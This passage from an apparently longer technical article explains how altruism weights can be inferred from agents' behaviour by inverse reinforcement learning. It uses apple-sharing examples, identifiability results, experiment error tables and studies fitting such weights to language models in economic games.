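*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to agents that may care about each other. Each agent has its own reward, which the observer can't see, and maximises that reward plus λ times the mean of the other group members' rewards, so α is λ/(n − 1) in a group of n.

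The basic difficulty is separating α, the weight Ann puts on her partner's payoff, from her own tastes. Suppose she can eat an apple or leave it for her partner to eat, and let v be what the apple is worth to her and b what it is worth to her partner. Eating it is better for her by v − αb. An observer who knows her precision can infer this difference from the share of apples she eats, but not v or α separately. Suppose that b is 1 for Bob, and that Ann's behaviour with him gives v − α = −0.1. She might get nothing from apples and have α = 0.1, value them at 0.4 and have α = 0.5, or value them at 0.9 and have α = 1.

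Suppose Ann is then paired with Carol, who values an apple at only 0.5, and Ann's behaviour gives v − 0.5α = 0.15. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.5α = 0.25, so α is 0.5 and an apple is worth 0.4 to Ann. The observer doesn't know Bob's and Carol's tastes at the start either, and so needs to see each of them in more than one group too.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version for games with many steps. An observer who sees only one group can't fully recover the agents' rewards, even knowing all the weights, because adding a potential-based bonus to a reward leaves behaviour unchanged. If there is one more agent than the game has places, and the observer sees each agent in two sufficiently different groups, the observer can identify every weight exactly and every reward up to a constant, and three groups can be enough.

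"Sufficiently different" is a condition on the rank of a matrix that describes how each action changes the state of the game. The condition fails if Carol behaves exactly as Bob does, because the second group then adds no information about Ann.

The proof shows that an observer who has Ann's weight slightly wrong can't still predict her behaviour correctly. To do so, the observer would need a second error that cancelled the first. An error in her own rewards can't do this, because the two groups would need different corrections. An error in the others' rewards would spoil the predictions of how the others behave in their own two groups. An error in her long-run prospects can't cancel the first either, because the rank condition lets those prospects shift only by a constant.

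### How accurate the estimates are

Villin and Dimitrakakis test two main ways of inferring the weight from observed play. The direct method proposes rewards and weights, computes the equilibrium they imply, and favours proposals that make the observed actions likely. The other method first estimates how each agent behaves in each group, without assuming anything about why. It then looks for rewards and weights under which each agent's behaviour is close to a sensible but error-prone reply to the others. Because it doesn't compute an equilibrium, it took about six minutes on the main test, compared with an hour and three quarters for the direct method.

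The experiments used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and a pool of four agents, which can form four groups of three. Every method got 200 runs of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among all four. The researchers scaled the errors so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
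| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Observing several groups clearly helps the behaviour-first method. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, even though the theory requires more than one. Both methods use prior assumptions about which rewards are plausible, and these may have supplied some of the missing information. In a separate test, making the prior on rewards nearly uniform made the reward estimates no better than random guessing. The direct method was less reliable in four-player games, where it got worse with more data.

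The estimates are less precise than an error of 0.024 suggests. The true values of λ ranged from −5 to 5. If random guessing means picking a value from that range, 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in λ, or 0.3 in α for a three-player game. The one-group error of 0.352 corresponds to about 1.2 in α.

In a second test, three simulated chefs, all slightly spiteful with weights between −0.25 and 0, worked in a kitchen in pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' rewards and built an artificial partner that could put any chosen weight on those rewards. When they inferred the rewards from all three pairs, a higher weight reliably helped the human-like chef working with the partner. When they used an older method that observed only one pair, a higher weight didn't help the chef and sometimes did harm, because the partner was promoting the wrong rewards.

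### If the assumptions are wrong

All these tests used simulated agents that behaved as the model assumes, so the errors were measured under favourable conditions. The assumption most likely to fail is that an agent puts the same weight on every other agent's payoff.

Suppose an apple is worth 0.4 to Ann, as before, but her weight is 0.5 on Bob and 1 on Carol, who is a close friend. Eating the apple is then worse by 0.1 with either of them, since 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1 with Bob and 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.1 with Carol. Because Ann's higher weight on Carol makes the two results equal, an observer who assumes a single weight has to conclude that α is 0, meaning Ann is completely selfish, and that she slightly dislikes apples.

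Observing Ann with a third partner can reveal the mistake. If Dave gets nothing from apples, eating one in his company is better for Ann by 0.4, but the observer's estimates predict that it is worse by 0.1. With real data, an evaluator can run the same check by fitting the model to some groups and testing its predictions on another. If the predictions fail, the weight may depend on the partner, though other assumptions could also be wrong.

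The model assumes that the agents know each other's tastes. If Ann wrongly thinks that Bob loves apples, she may leave him one that he doesn't want. The model also assumes that all agents have the same precision, which puts their rewards on a common scale. If Bob is only half as precise as Ann, his preferences look half as strong as they are, and her weight on them looks twice as large as it is.

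The weight was hardest to estimate when agents chose almost at random or almost perfectly. Random choices reveal little about preferences, and perfect choices reveal only which option is better. In the apple example, the observer can learn how much better one option is only if the agents make mistakes at a known rate.

### Weights fitted to language models

Abels and colleagues fitted preferences and decision errors together when they estimated weights for three language models. Their utility function includes the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two, and an environmental outcome. Five other parameters describe how the model makes decisions: its precision, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, its tendency to repeat its last action, and its chance of choosing at random. Without these parameters, a model that contributed little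 because it planned badly could look selfish.

Each model played 500 versions of a public goods game, a game of managing a shared resource, and a *collective-risk dilemma*, in which both players may lose money if they contribute too little. When they were not told what to value, the models looked close to selfish in all three games, which disagrees with their answers to the allocation questions in the previous section.

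Partners often did well in the collective-risk and shared-resource games anyway. Contributing enough to prevent a loss protects both players, and using less of a crowded resource can raise a player's own return. An evaluator who inferred a high α from these choices would be wrong.

The two measurements agree much better when a model has clear instructions. Abels and colleagues asked the models to adopt 24 sets of priorities described in words. When the instructions gave no weight to the partner, the partner's estimated share of the total weight on payoffs averaged 0.05 in games and 0.01 in allocation choices. When the instructions gave all the weight to the partner, the shares were 0.93 and 0.96. The method can therefore detect large differences in altruism, but these results don't show that it can distinguish α = 0.3 from α = 0.5.

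Parameters fitted to a model's choices in one game usually predicted its choices in another at least as accurately as the assumption that it followed its instructions perfectly. Abels and colleagues caution that fitting preferences and errors together doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them. They also used only one description of each game, so other wordings might produce different weights.

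Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compare people with agents that run on Llama-3.3-70B. Two players each choose one of nine locations, where higher numbers bring larger rewards and more risk of an attack. Both end up at the midpoint between their choices and receive the same payoff. Each player first predicts the other's choice, and the researchers estimate how much weight the player puts on that prediction relative to its own preferred location. The average weight was 0.21 for the agents and 0.34 for people. The weight was zero or negative for 42% of agents and 22% of people.

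The fitted weight measures how far a player goes along with its partner's choice, which might reflect kindness towards a partner with different feelings about risk, but could also be conformity. It is not an altruism weight, because both players always receive the same payoff, so an agent with any α above −1 would rank the locations exactly as a selfish agent does.

Results from Okada and colleagues raise doubts about treating a partner weight as a fixed trait. They gave the agents cautious, neutral or bold attitudes to risk. The average weight was 0.31 when two bold agents met, 0.00 for bold and neutral agents, 0.12 for bold and cautious ones, and 0.39 for cautious and neutral ones. If each type had a fixed weight, the first three figures would imply an average of −0.19 for the last pairing. Part of the discrepancy may come from measurement, since the weight is hard to estimate when both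 partners want similar locations.

Fitted parameters can also look more definite than the observed choices justify. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had the small model Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game and estimated its dislike of being behind, e, at 0.454. But they report that it accepted practically any positive offer. Accepting 1 out of 10 requires 1 − 8e to be at least zero, so e can't be above 0.125. A model with e = 0.454 would refuse even 2 out of 10. When a responder accepts even the lowest possible offer, its choices give only an upper limit on e.

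### A point, a range or nothing

The claims an evaluator may make depend on what the data rule out. The table assumes that the agent maximises its own payoff plus α times the other player's, and the rows about Game A also assume that the agent made no mistake.

| Data | Justified claim about α |
|---|---|
| One cooperative choice in Game A, expectation unknown | At least 1/4 |
| One defection in Game A, expectation unknown | At most 2/3 |
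| In Game A, cooperation with a known cooperator and defection against a known defector | Between 1/4 and 2/3 |
| Cooperation with a partner the agent expects to meet again | Nothing, unless the evaluator can model the future rounds |
| One group's play, with the agents' tastes unknown | Nothing from the play alone |
| Many imperfect choices with varied, known payoffs and known partner behaviour | A point, with a margin of error |
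| Several different groups, with tastes unknown but a fixed weight towards everyone | A point, with a margin of error |

Even the ranges are conditional if the evaluator hasn't ruled out inequity aversion or a moral rule. For example, the third row also describes someone who copies their partner, so the evaluator would need Game B as well to tell the two apart.

A point estimate isn't always more useful than a range. If α is 0.5 give or take 0.3, it could be below both thresholds in Game A, between them, or above both, so the evaluator can't tell whether the agent would exploit a cooperator or let a defector exploit it. The evaluator could answer both questions without estimating α by having the agent play two rounds against partners whose moves the agent knows in advance.
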